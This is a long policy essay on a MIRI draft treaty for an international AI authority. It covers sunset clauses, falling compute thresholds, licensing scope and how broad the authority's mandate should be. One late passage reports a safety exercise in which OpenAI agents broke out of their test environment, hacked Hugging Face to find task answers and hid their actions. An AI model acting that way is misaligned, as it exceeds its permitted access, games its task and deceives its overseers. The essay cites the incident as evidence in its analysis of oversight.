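After Watergate, Congress wanted investigations of senior officials that a president couldn't easily stop. A 1978 law let a panel of judges appoint prosecutors, later called independent counsels, and was set to expire after five years. Congress renewed it twice, let it lapse in 1992 and revived it in 1994. Kenneth Starr then took over an investigation into a failed Arkansas land deal and expanded it to President Clinton's statements about his affair with Monica Lewinsky. The attorney general and the judges approved the expansion, but many Democrats saw Starr as a prosecutor looking for any crime he could find.

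Republicans had complained just as bitterly about the long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. By 1999 the law had been used against both parties, and Starr himself advised the Senate not to renew it. It expired that June, though investigations already under way could continue, and the last ended in 2006. For new cases, the Justice Department adopted rules under which the attorney general appoints and supervises a special counsel.

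The independent counsel law is the best of these examples in favor of sunsets. Congress could let it expire without agreeing on what was wrong with it, and a more limited arrangement replaced the law. But the country could manage without independent counsels for a while, which isn't true of every safety power.

From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required plants with dangerous chemicals to have security plans and check staff against the government's list of suspected terrorists. The programme expired on 28 July 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House had voted overwhelmingly for a two-year extension, but a motion to consider it was blocked in the Senate shortly before the summer recess. Senator Rand Paul objected that the programme burdened businesses, kept new firms out of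 the industry and duplicated other agencies' work.

He had a point about duplication. A 2021 audit found that six of eight other federal programmes had some requirements that overlapped with the chemical standards. It also found gaps where the standards exempted certain plants. Congress could have removed the overlap and filled the gaps, but the lapse ended the useful requirements too.

The responsible agency said that it was missing an average of 160 inspections and 9,000 terrorist-list checks a month, figures repeated in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). At those rates, it would have missed about 5,900 inspections and 330,000 checks by September 2026. That month the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported in *Chemical Security* that 89 million people had lived or worked near a high-risk plant in 2025. Companies can't check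 names against the terrorist list themselves, and the agency was still exploring whether it could offer the checks under a different law. Its chemical security staff had also fallen from 214 to 52 in a year, though the lapse may not be the only reason.

The programme lapsed without anyone having to show that the danger had passed, or even that the programme had exceeded its mandate. If inspectors had been refusing permits because they disliked a plant's owners, the lapse would have ended that abuse too, but safety would have suffered just as much.

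### Narrowing a reviewer without a deadline

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, when scientists feared that moving genes between species might create new diseases. Its early rules required special review of the riskier experiments. The feared diseases didn't appear, and within a few years NIH had exempted most experiments or left them to local committees. The national committee then began reviewing proposed human gene therapy trials in public. NIH ended the committee's power to approve individual trials in 1997 and its review of trials altogether in 2019, when the committee became a general advisory body on new biotechnologies.

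Like other federal advisory committees, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee needed a new charter every two years, but officials renewed it routinely. NIH narrowed the committee's role through separate decisions, which it could make because evidence of safety had built up and the Food and Drug Administration also regulated gene therapy. AI reviewers may find such evidence harder to build up because the catastrophes they guard against are so rare.

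Research on whether sunsets shrink mandates is thin and mostly American. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states passed laws that would close agencies unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney reported in *Sunset* (1990) that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended those laws. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015) that bills in Congress were more likely to pass if they contained a sunset. A sunset may therefore help a broad power become law by reassuring people who would otherwise oppose it.

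Neither study measures whether officials stay closer to their original purpose when their powers have an expiry date. Comparing powers with and without sunset clauses would be difficult anyway, because legislators tend to add the clauses to powers they already distrust. If those powers later grew more than others, we couldn't tell whether the clauses had failed or had prevented even more growth.

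### Duration and review in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty has no expiry date, so neither the United States nor China can end it for both by refusing to renew it. Either can withdraw, but it must give up its monitored chips and declare that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and other members may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence. An expiry date would make leaving much easier, since a government could wait, decline to renew and keep its chips. As the date approached, both governments would have reason to prepare training runs to start as soon as the treaty expired.

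Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a long halt. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Leaders could still end the halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough.

The draft has no expiry date. It has review conferences every three years, but these can only assess the treaty. A country that thought the inspectors had become censors could complain at each conference, and the United States and China could ignore the complaint. Scher and colleagues cite the NPT's reviews as a way to adapt a treaty that is hard to amend, but three of those reviews in a row have ended in deadlock, so the model looks unpromising. The draft's reviews would be more useful if members could examine the authority's refusals beforehand.

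The only real sunset in the draft is the 30-day limit on the Director-General's emergency changes, but no provision stops the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31. Either government could veto the repeat, but a change that should need both governments' approval could continue for as long as neither objected. A ban on repeats, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would prevent this. Ordinary changes, such as a wider definition of restricted research, don't expire at all.

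### When would the restrictions end?

The draft's articles contain no test for lifting the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions that governments might adopt:

- researchers have solved problems in controlling AI successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods for controlling superintelligence work;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
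- a cautious, globally monitored project exists to develop the technology.

They add that leaders might also require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability.

These extra conditions could widen the treaty's purpose without changing the grounds for refusing an application. Suppose researchers solve the control problem but unemployment remains high. The publisher would still need the inspectors' permission because of unemployment, even though the inspectors never mention jobs when they review an application. If governments had openly written that condition into the treaty, this wouldn't be mission creep, but the authority would no longer exist only to prevent catastrophe.

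Each condition also makes it less likely that the halt will ever end. If four conditions each had an independent 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance of meeting all four would be 41%. With three more, it would fall to 21%. The conditions aren't independent, but adding more still lowers the chance of meeting them all. Either government could also use a vague condition to prolong the halt. For example, there is no agreed measure of when power is too concentrated, and the two governments judging this would themselves be very powerful.

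Scher and colleagues could reply that a safe superintelligence might still put nearly everyone out of work or make a few people impossible to remove from power. Governments may be right to wait until they have an answer. But they could decide that separately, and give the job of dealing with unemployment to a body that doesn't approve training runs.

### Letting additions expire

A sunset clause covering the whole treaty could be disastrous, because the danger would remain after the restrictions expired. A 30-year halt that had to be renewed every three years would need nine renewals. If each had a 90% chance of success, the halt would have only a 39% chance of lasting the full 30 years. If it lapsed, developers would still have the chips, along with any better training methods found in the meantime.

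This is a good reason to keep the core limits permanent, but it doesn't apply equally to every power added later. The following split is only an illustration, and it assumes the charter contains a closed list of grounds for refusal.

| Part of the treaty | Duration | If governments don't renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits, chip registration and the original grounds for refusal | Permanent | No renewal needed |
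| A new ground for refusal | Three years | The original list applies |
| A wider definition of restricted research | Two years | The earlier definition applies |
| A cap on chip production | Two years | Factories may produce more, but owners must still register large clusters |
| An emergency change | 30 days, with no repeat on the same facts | The earlier rule applies |

If governments approve a lower compute threshold solely to keep up with better algorithms, it should be permanent. If it expired, the old, higher threshold would return even though smaller runs had become more dangerous.

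Governments would have less leverage under this arrangement. In the earlier example, China could extract a large payment because the whole treaty was at stake. If the only thing expiring were an addition worth 1 unit to the United States, Washington wouldn't pay more than 1 unit to keep it. Governments should also vote on each addition separately, so that nobody can make a vote on a biological danger depend on a new rule about separatists.

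A useful addition could still lapse during an unrelated dispute, as section 702 did. Existing refusals could remain in force for a year, which would give governments time to restore the ground for refusal without letting the refused projects start. But new applicants could apply during the gap, so some dangerous runs might go ahead. Governments that couldn't accept this risk for a particular danger would have to add that danger to the permanent list by amendment and defend the choice to the other members.

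## Would the body become a licensing authority over all advanced AI?

A licensing authority is a body whose permission people generally need to develop or release AI. For new general-purpose models, the MIRI draft would come close to creating one on its first day, because it bans training runs the size of today's leading ones and requires approval for many smaller ones. It is unclear how far the need for permission would spread to small training runs and to other activities, such as running models, doing research and buying chips. Each reduction in the compute threshold to keep pace with better algorithms would bring more people under the authority, even if every official were honest and indifferent to politics.

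### From a week on 16 chips to a day on one

If the authority wants to review every model above a fixed level of capability, its threshold has to fall as fast as the computation needed to reach that level. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, a hundredfold reduction takes

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The approval threshold would then be 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10²². Sixteen H100s, each performing 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would reach it in 1.75 hours, and a single H100 would take 28 hours.

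Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10²² partly because hobbyists are unlikely to pass it by accident. If the threshold were 10²⁰, someone could easily do so with one rented chip. The publisher in the border province could also do much less training without a permit. It could continue training an existing model with 70 billion weights on only 240 million word fragments, instead of 24 billion. The smaller amount is somewhat more than 1,000 books.

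The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall too. Otherwise, once a run of 10²² FLOP could produce what takes 10²⁴ today, someone with 16 unregistered H100s could finish that run in a week. At the threefold rate, the limit would fall to one H100 in 2.5 years. In 4.2 years it would fall to about a sixth of an H100, roughly the speed of a high-end gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem, but they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

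The authority wouldn't have to lower its threshold every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a training threshold "must be lowered" once people can train a catastrophically dangerous model beneath it. Barnett also worked on the MIRI draft, whose thresholds start below the level its drafters expect to be dangerous. If danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, that level would take 8.4 years to fall to the approval threshold at the threefold rate. But nobody knows where danger begins, so cautious officials would probably lower the threshold much earlier.

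### Estimates of the yearly fall

The threefold figure comes from data that end in 2023, and it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some newer estimates are close to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold.

Estimates that also count later training are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review of the evidence, gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability score with the least computation. It finds 16× or 60× per year, depending on how the scores are combined, and forecasts about 20× for the following year.

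Experiments at small scale give lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations one at a time to see how much each had contributed. They estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for small training runs by a factor of less than 100 in total between 2012 and 2023, whereas an earlier study had put the factor at 22,000. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and datasets of different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

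| Source | Yearly fall | Years for a hundredfold fall | Years for the cluster limit to fall from 16 H100s to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | Under 1.5× | Over 11 | Over 6.6 |
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.9× | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 2.6–6.6 | 1.5–4.0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 3.7 | 2.2 |
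| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Epoch AI's figure is probably the best to use while companies keep racing, because it includes the later training that produced much of the recent progress. It is still a guess, and Epoch AI calls the evidence shoddy. The MIRI draft based its thresholds on mid-2025 algorithms. To catch the same capabilities in December 2026, the approval threshold would have to fall to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at the threefold rate, or 4 × 10²⁰ at the tenfold rate.

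The evaluation group METR has newer evidence on a different measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses how badly successive OpenAI models predicted unseen computer code after pretraining. This error, called loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Developers can reduce loss by using better methods or more computation, so the faster fall in loss doesn't mean that the threshold has to fall seven times as fast.

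The jump may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI fixed old problems with pretraining and then applied two years of delayed research and extra chips almost at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the test dataset was small. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from a METR investigation that AI has helped Anthropic make progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress in algorithmic efficiency sped up by the same amount, the hundredfold fall that Epoch AI puts at two years would take one.

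A more efficient method lowers a model's loss and so brings it closer to a limit on loss, which might avoid the problem of a falling threshold. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

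Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that downloadable reasoning models with the same loss still improve in capability about half as fast as the best such models. The authority would therefore have to tighten a limit on loss too, though more slowly. It would also still have to find the small training runs before it could measure them.

### Running models, moving chips and doing research

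The MIRI draft treats existing models as safe, so it lets people run them without prior approval. Barnett explains that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, the authority would therefore have to look for prohibited uses, even on small clusters, or check that chips run only approved models. The second method amounts to licensing every model that people want to use, however little computation its training took.

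Destroying the dangerous model wouldn't solve this, because a government can't prove to its rivals that no copies remain. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore thinks it would be much easier never to train such a model.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to develop directly harmful ones. If Cotra is right that models are speeding up Anthropic's research, some current models may already meet this definition, although speeding up research isn't the same as helping to build something that could kill millions. An authority founded in 2027 might therefore have to start by reviewing models already in use.

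Control over chips is another route to general licensing. Nearly every large cluster would be in a declared facility, and the authority could ask governments to consolidate the chips into fewer sites. Barnett also recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. Small developers would then depend on a few companies that need to stay on good terms with the authority, though registering a cluster isn't the same as getting permission to train.

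Article V of the MIRI draft also requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval before AI chips are moved within a country or across a border. The article lists no grounds for refusal. Its phrase "any planned transfer" would literally include one graphics card, although another paragraph asks only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside large clusters. If the publisher bought its 64 H100s instead of renting them, officials could stop the project before there was a training run to review.

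Research limits extend the authority's reach to people who own no chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Barnett suggests tracking these researchers and interviewing them regularly. If most efficiency gains come from data, as Patel and Han found, effective limits would have to cover new ways of selecting and cleaning text. Officials might then have to ask the publisher how it chose material from its archive, even though they had no interest in the massacre.

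### Legal reach and practical reach

An authority's practical reach is everything that nobody dares to do without asking it. This may be wider or narrower than its legal reach, which is everything that needs its permission under the rules.

Uncertainty about how to count computation would extend the body's practical reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the computation used to generate artificial training data, to test methods that fail, or to repeat work after a crash. Suppose the publisher plans a run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the current threshold, but has to repeat 15% of the work after a crash. If the repeated work counts, the total rises to 1.035 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the threshold, and the run needed a permit. Because the MIRI draft assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits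 without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, the publisher would be wise to ask the body first.

Cloud companies and insurers might want a letter from the authority even for much smaller projects. OpenAI already waited for consent that no published rule required when it limited a launch at the US government's request in June 2026. Nobody knows how many small developers would do the same, because no approval authority exists.

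With a very low threshold, the body could have legal authority over more runs than it could control in practice. One H100 could complete about 310 runs of 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, so 1,000 of them could generate 310,000 applications. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present to approve each one. Many people would ignore the rule, and officials would have to choose which offenders to pursue. A government could then have an organization it dislikes punished for something that thousands of other people do every day.

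### What could keep the scope narrow

The cost of checking so many small runs is also a good reason to expect that governments won't lower the threshold that far. They might instead accept more risk, or try to slow the improvements that make small runs dangerous.

Capping large training runs could slow those improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more computation in larger runs, so developers who couldn't scale up would gain less from changes like these. Small developers can also benefit from larger models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training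 computation. A cap would prevent developers from training better models to distil, though they could still distil existing ones.

If the rate fell to the small-scale figure from Gundlach and colleagues, a hundredfold reduction would take more than 11 years, and limits on research might lengthen that. But Epoch AI notes that the experiments behind the figure used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that applying the results at 10²³ FLOP requires a very large extrapolation. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress at the threefold yearly rate. Limits on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

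Exemptions for specialized systems narrow the scope only if people can use them without asking for approval. If the charter exempts models that only read X-rays, a hospital can check the definition and start training. Under the MIRI draft, the authority has to authorize the exemption, so the hospital would still need permission. Drafters would have to define automatic exemptions tightly, because a specialized model can be dangerous too.

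Remote monitoring could reduce the need for central facilities. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips will eventually allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. Barnett wants new chips to prove their location before they will work. If both worked reliably, owners could perhaps keep larger clusters on their own premises, and the authority wouldn't have to control access to a few big sites. But once chips must prove their location, governments could later require them to prove that they are running an approved model. Cheap monitoring would also help the authority afford a lower threshold.

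### Regulating companies instead of training runs

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the developer, for example by covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier. The rules would often concern how a company operates, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff. Their proposal would not require approval for each training run, but it leaves the strictness of the rules open, so legislators could add approvals.

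Critics say compute thresholds cover both too much and too little. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics expected it to cover far more than the leading models as computing got cheaper, so legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million. But the bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics.

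Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate whoever is at the frontier, so they worry that a fixed threshold will eventually cover too many developers. MIRI has nearly the opposite worry, that the same threshold will eventually cover too few, because it wants to stop every model above a fixed level of danger. As algorithms become more efficient, a regulator that follows the frontier can keep supervising about ten companies, while one that covers every model above a fixed level of danger gets more applicants.

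Entity-based regulation gives up control over small developers. If the computation needed to train a model fell a hundredfold, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million, even at today's chip prices. A company with that budget would probably be far below any spending threshold. If its model could guide someone through making a pathogen, the company's small size would not reduce the danger.

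It also provides weaker assurance between rival governments. American officials could inspect the accounts of American companies, but China would also want to know about secret government projects, which may not be organized as companies. Barnett argues that verifying such things requires tracking chips, and that looser systems suit only governments willing to accept less assurance and therefore less safety.

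The approach offers mixed protection against political review. The publisher would need no permit, and nobody would have a reason to open its archive. But officials would supervise a large developer continuously, and those with a grudge could start an inquiry without waiting for the developer to apply for anything. The Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic gives large developers good reason to worry about this.

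### When the answer is yes

The body would become a general licensing authority if governments told it to keep every model above a fixed capability under review while algorithms kept improving at anything like recent rates. It could become one much sooner if a dangerous model already existed and people could run it on a few chips. Governments would then want to control which models people run, and they couldn't do that with a training threshold. In late 2026, the second possibility looks more urgent because companies are already using their models to speed up AI research.

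The scope could stay narrow if governments acted before anyone trained such a model, and if the research limits worked on AI systems as well as people. A charter could also set a floor, for example by forbidding the authority to require permits for training runs below 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that in about 18 hours, so the floor would protect many small projects but leave some dangerous ones unreviewed as algorithms improved. Governments unwilling to accept that risk would probably end up licensing almost everyone who trains a model.

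## Should the mandate be narrow, broad or not exist at all?

If the authority ends up licensing almost everyone who trains a model, the limits on what it may judge matter even more. Some people would limit reviewers to catastrophic risk. Others want AI regulators to also weigh jobs, rights and concentrated power, and a third group doesn't trust anyone with the power to approve AI. Most of them write about national regulators or finished products, so their arguments need some adapting to fit an international authority that reviews workloads.

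### Catastrophic risk only

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, opposes almost all regulation of technology but makes an exception for catastrophic risks from AI, according to *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, in the newsletter thezvi. It also describes an editorial in which Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden's White House on AI, called for cooperation with China on catastrophic risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, would accept formal review of the leading laboratories' biggest models, but wants to limit it "to where it is actually necessary".

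A further reason to keep an international authority's mandate narrow is that rival governments have to consent to it. Suppose one government wants the authority to protect jobs, another social stability and a third human rights, but all three fear an engineered pandemic. A charter limited to catastrophe wouldn't require any of them to accept a ground for refusing workloads that it dislikes. If the charter also included the other three grounds, each government would get the one it wanted plus two that its rivals could use against its own companies.

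A narrow mandate also makes refusals easier to accept. If the authority refused the publisher in the border province because of a pathogen test, the publisher could ask someone else to repeat the test. There would be no test to repeat if the authority had instead refused because it found the archive bad for social stability.

There is some evidence from American politics that opponents can agree about catastrophic AI risks. In September 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). It asked for binding safety standards and independent audits because advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The day before, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley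 and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their joint AI bill.

But the letter describes a minimum, and the signatories also want Congress to consider other measures, such as protecting children from chatbots. Opponents can also agree on things that have little to do with catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have joined in opposing data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Governments can also trade concessions, as the Arab states did when they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. So preventing catastrophe isn't the only possible basis for a treaty, though it probably requires the least of governments that disagree about nearly everything else.

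### Jobs, rights and power, decided openly

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale propose making high-risk AI unlawful until its developer has justified it. They take the term "high-risk" from the draft of the EU's AI Act, which applied it to AI in products such as cars and medical devices, and in areas such as education, hiring and policing. Before selling such a system, the developer would have to prove that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. The public could read the justification or a summary of it. The publisher could probably train its model without a licence, but would need one to sell the model to schools for marking exams.

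Malgieri and Pasquale want this review to happen before release because a later ban can itself hurt people. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot that many users had come to depend on. Malgieri and Pasquale think the ban was justified, but losing the chatbot distressed some users. Once people depended on it, officials risked doing harm whether they blocked it or left it available.

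Malgieri and Pasquale also want officials to judge purpose. Researchers have found that people who search for information about Parkinson's disease tend to move a computer mouse with tiny, distinctive tremors that software can detect. A licensing authority could let a hospital use this finding for early diagnosis and forbid a company from using it to discriminate against sick people. The hospital and the company would use the same software, so an official who ignored purpose would have to allow both uses or neither.

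Even an authority limited to preventing catastrophes would have to make value judgments. Suppose a medical model would save 2,000 lives but carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 million people, or 1,000 deaths on average. Someone who counts expected deaths would approve it, but someone who gives extra weight to enormous disasters might refuse. Tests can't settle that disagreement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examine how the draft AI Act handled the similar problem of deciding what remaining risk was acceptable without placing a disproportionate burden on companies. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains how precaution and proportionality shape the Act's controls before release.

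Supporters of a narrow mandate can accept this point. Legislators make a value judgement when they set a speed limit, but a police officer measuring a car's speed doesn't need to know whether the driver is going to a protest. Similarly, governments could publicly set the acceptable level of catastrophic risk and leave reviewers to measure whether a workload exceeds it.

The argument that other harms are serious enough to justify refusing a project is harder to answer. The MIRI draft defends its controls partly by warning that, without an agreement, a few people would end up in charge of superintelligence. If that is a reason to restrict AI, it seems odd to let reviewers stop a model that might kill millions but not one that would make its owner impossible to remove from power. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, complains that the dominant vision of AI already concentrates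 decisions in "an engineering elite". The paper was criticizing developers, but a board of engineers reviewing everyone's workloads would be open to the same complaint.

Legislators have begun to propose mandates that include economic harm. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a March 2026 bill, would stop AI data centres from being built or upgraded until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions. Those laws would have to require the government to approve AI products before release and ensure that they didn't threaten "the health and well-being of working families", civil rights or the future of humanity. They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. An official under this mandate could refuse the publisher's model to protect translators without mission creep, because Congress would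 have chosen that ground for refusal.

The broad position is weakest at limiting what officials could refuse. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that the grounds for denying a licence need more work, and they expect regulators to spend more and more time defining permissible purposes. Anyone worried about mission creep could read that as a forecast of it. Their comparison of licences to parade permits doesn't help much. The Supreme Court upheld Chicago's park permits because none of the grounds for refusal concerned the message, whereas officials deciding whether a use of AI is "appropriate" must form an opinion about that use.

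### No power to approve

The Cato Institute predicts that giving a regulator the power to decide when a model is safe enough will bring "regulatory capture, politicization, and legal uncertainty". It expects officials to punish companies they dislike, and thinks the danger is particular to AI because people use it to express themselves. On this view, publishers are best protected if nobody has the power to refuse them approval.

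Cato asks Congress for a regime set out in law that applies only to "significant risks", so it doesn't reject a mandate entirely. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a November piece by its analyst Londono (2026), calls for light-touch rules that address "core concerns". Someone who wants no approval power at all has to explain what would prevent disasters instead. The usual alternatives are liability, disclosure and resilience.

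Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted legislation to make it easier to sue them. Liability works reasonably well for harms that a company can afford. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 million. It therefore has about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

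Disclosure leaves the decision to release a model with the company but lets others see the risks. In June 2026 two House members, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, proposed making large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Senators later discussed a stricter rule that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could then question developers closely without making them all wait for permission, though politically motivated officials could still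 choose whom to question.

Resilience means preparing society to withstand dangerous uses of AI, for example by fixing software flaws quickly or detecting new diseases early. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would leave gaps in any system that relied on stopping people from training or obtaining them. They also warn against protecting the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Someone who agrees with all this could still want some licensing, but society would rely on it less.

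Preparation is slow, however. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. But resilience also helps against dangers that nobody submits for approval, and measures such as better disease surveillance create no reason to read the publisher's archive.

### How likely and how sudden is catastrophe?

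The biggest disagreement is about how great the danger is. Suppose an authority halves the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would kill 10 million people. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the authority saves 5,000 lives a year on average. If it was 1 in a million, the authority saves five. People who accept the higher probability may tolerate a good deal of political abuse, while those who accept the lower one could reasonably refuse to tolerate any, even if both groups agree completely about how officials behave.

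The speed of AI's effects also matters, because courts and legislators can respond to early harms if the effects arrive gradually. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. This develops the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If later papers began to pass review, a sudden jump in capability would look more likely, which should move people who hold this view toward controls before training.

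The METR finding that AI has at least doubled Anthropic's pace of progress doesn't contradict those results, because AI can greatly speed up researchers without replacing them. Models that fail at open-ended research may also still be dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. Success at hacking is easy to check, since an intruder knows whether the break-in worked.

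In a safety exercise that Axios describes, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment, hacked into the company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assigned task, and tried to hide what they were doing. This is good evidence that loss of control can happen, but weaker evidence of how often a catastrophe would follow, because the attack was far from mass death. Supporters of approval should become less worried if defenders repeatedly contained attacks by the most capable models in realistic exercises, including attacks the defenders hadn't prepared for.

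### Can officials keep to a narrow rule?

The case for a narrow mandate depends on officials staying within it, and the record is mixed. ICANN's lawyers kept it out of regulating content, but the World Bank's lawyers stretched the meaning of "economic". People who want no approval power expect officials to stretch "catastrophic" too. Those who want a broad mandate expect the same, and would rather write the other grounds for decisions into the charter, where everyone can argue about them.

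An authority could test itself with invented applications, like the ones researchers sent to university ethics boards in 1985. The applications would come in pairs with the same code, computation and safety results but different politics. If reviewers treated both versions alike, critics of approval would lose some of their best evidence. But the authority would need about 200 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 20% at the usual standard of statistical significance. An authority with 50 real applicants a year would struggle to submit that many fakes without its staff noticing, so its supporters might have to rely on published reasons for its decisions for a long time.

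Supporters of a narrow mandate should change their minds if reviewers keep refusing projects they dislike despite a fixed list of grounds for refusal, published decisions and an independent tribunal. They would then have to choose between an openly political mandate and no approval power. Supporters of a broad mandate should reconsider if ordinary tax, employment and competition laws are coping with AI's effects, because the authority would then add little except another place to argue. Their case would be stronger if job losses came too quickly for those laws to work.

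### Hidden and open judgement

Before the June 2026 executive order, the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model. The European Union had been pressing for its important firms to get access. Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether officials had a security concern or were punishing the Europeans, and outsiders couldn't tell. He thinks controls of this kind will by default become "a weapon of insiders against outsiders", although clear rules can reduce the abuse. Even Cato considers the informal system worse than formal licensing, because nobody can trace or dispute its decisions.

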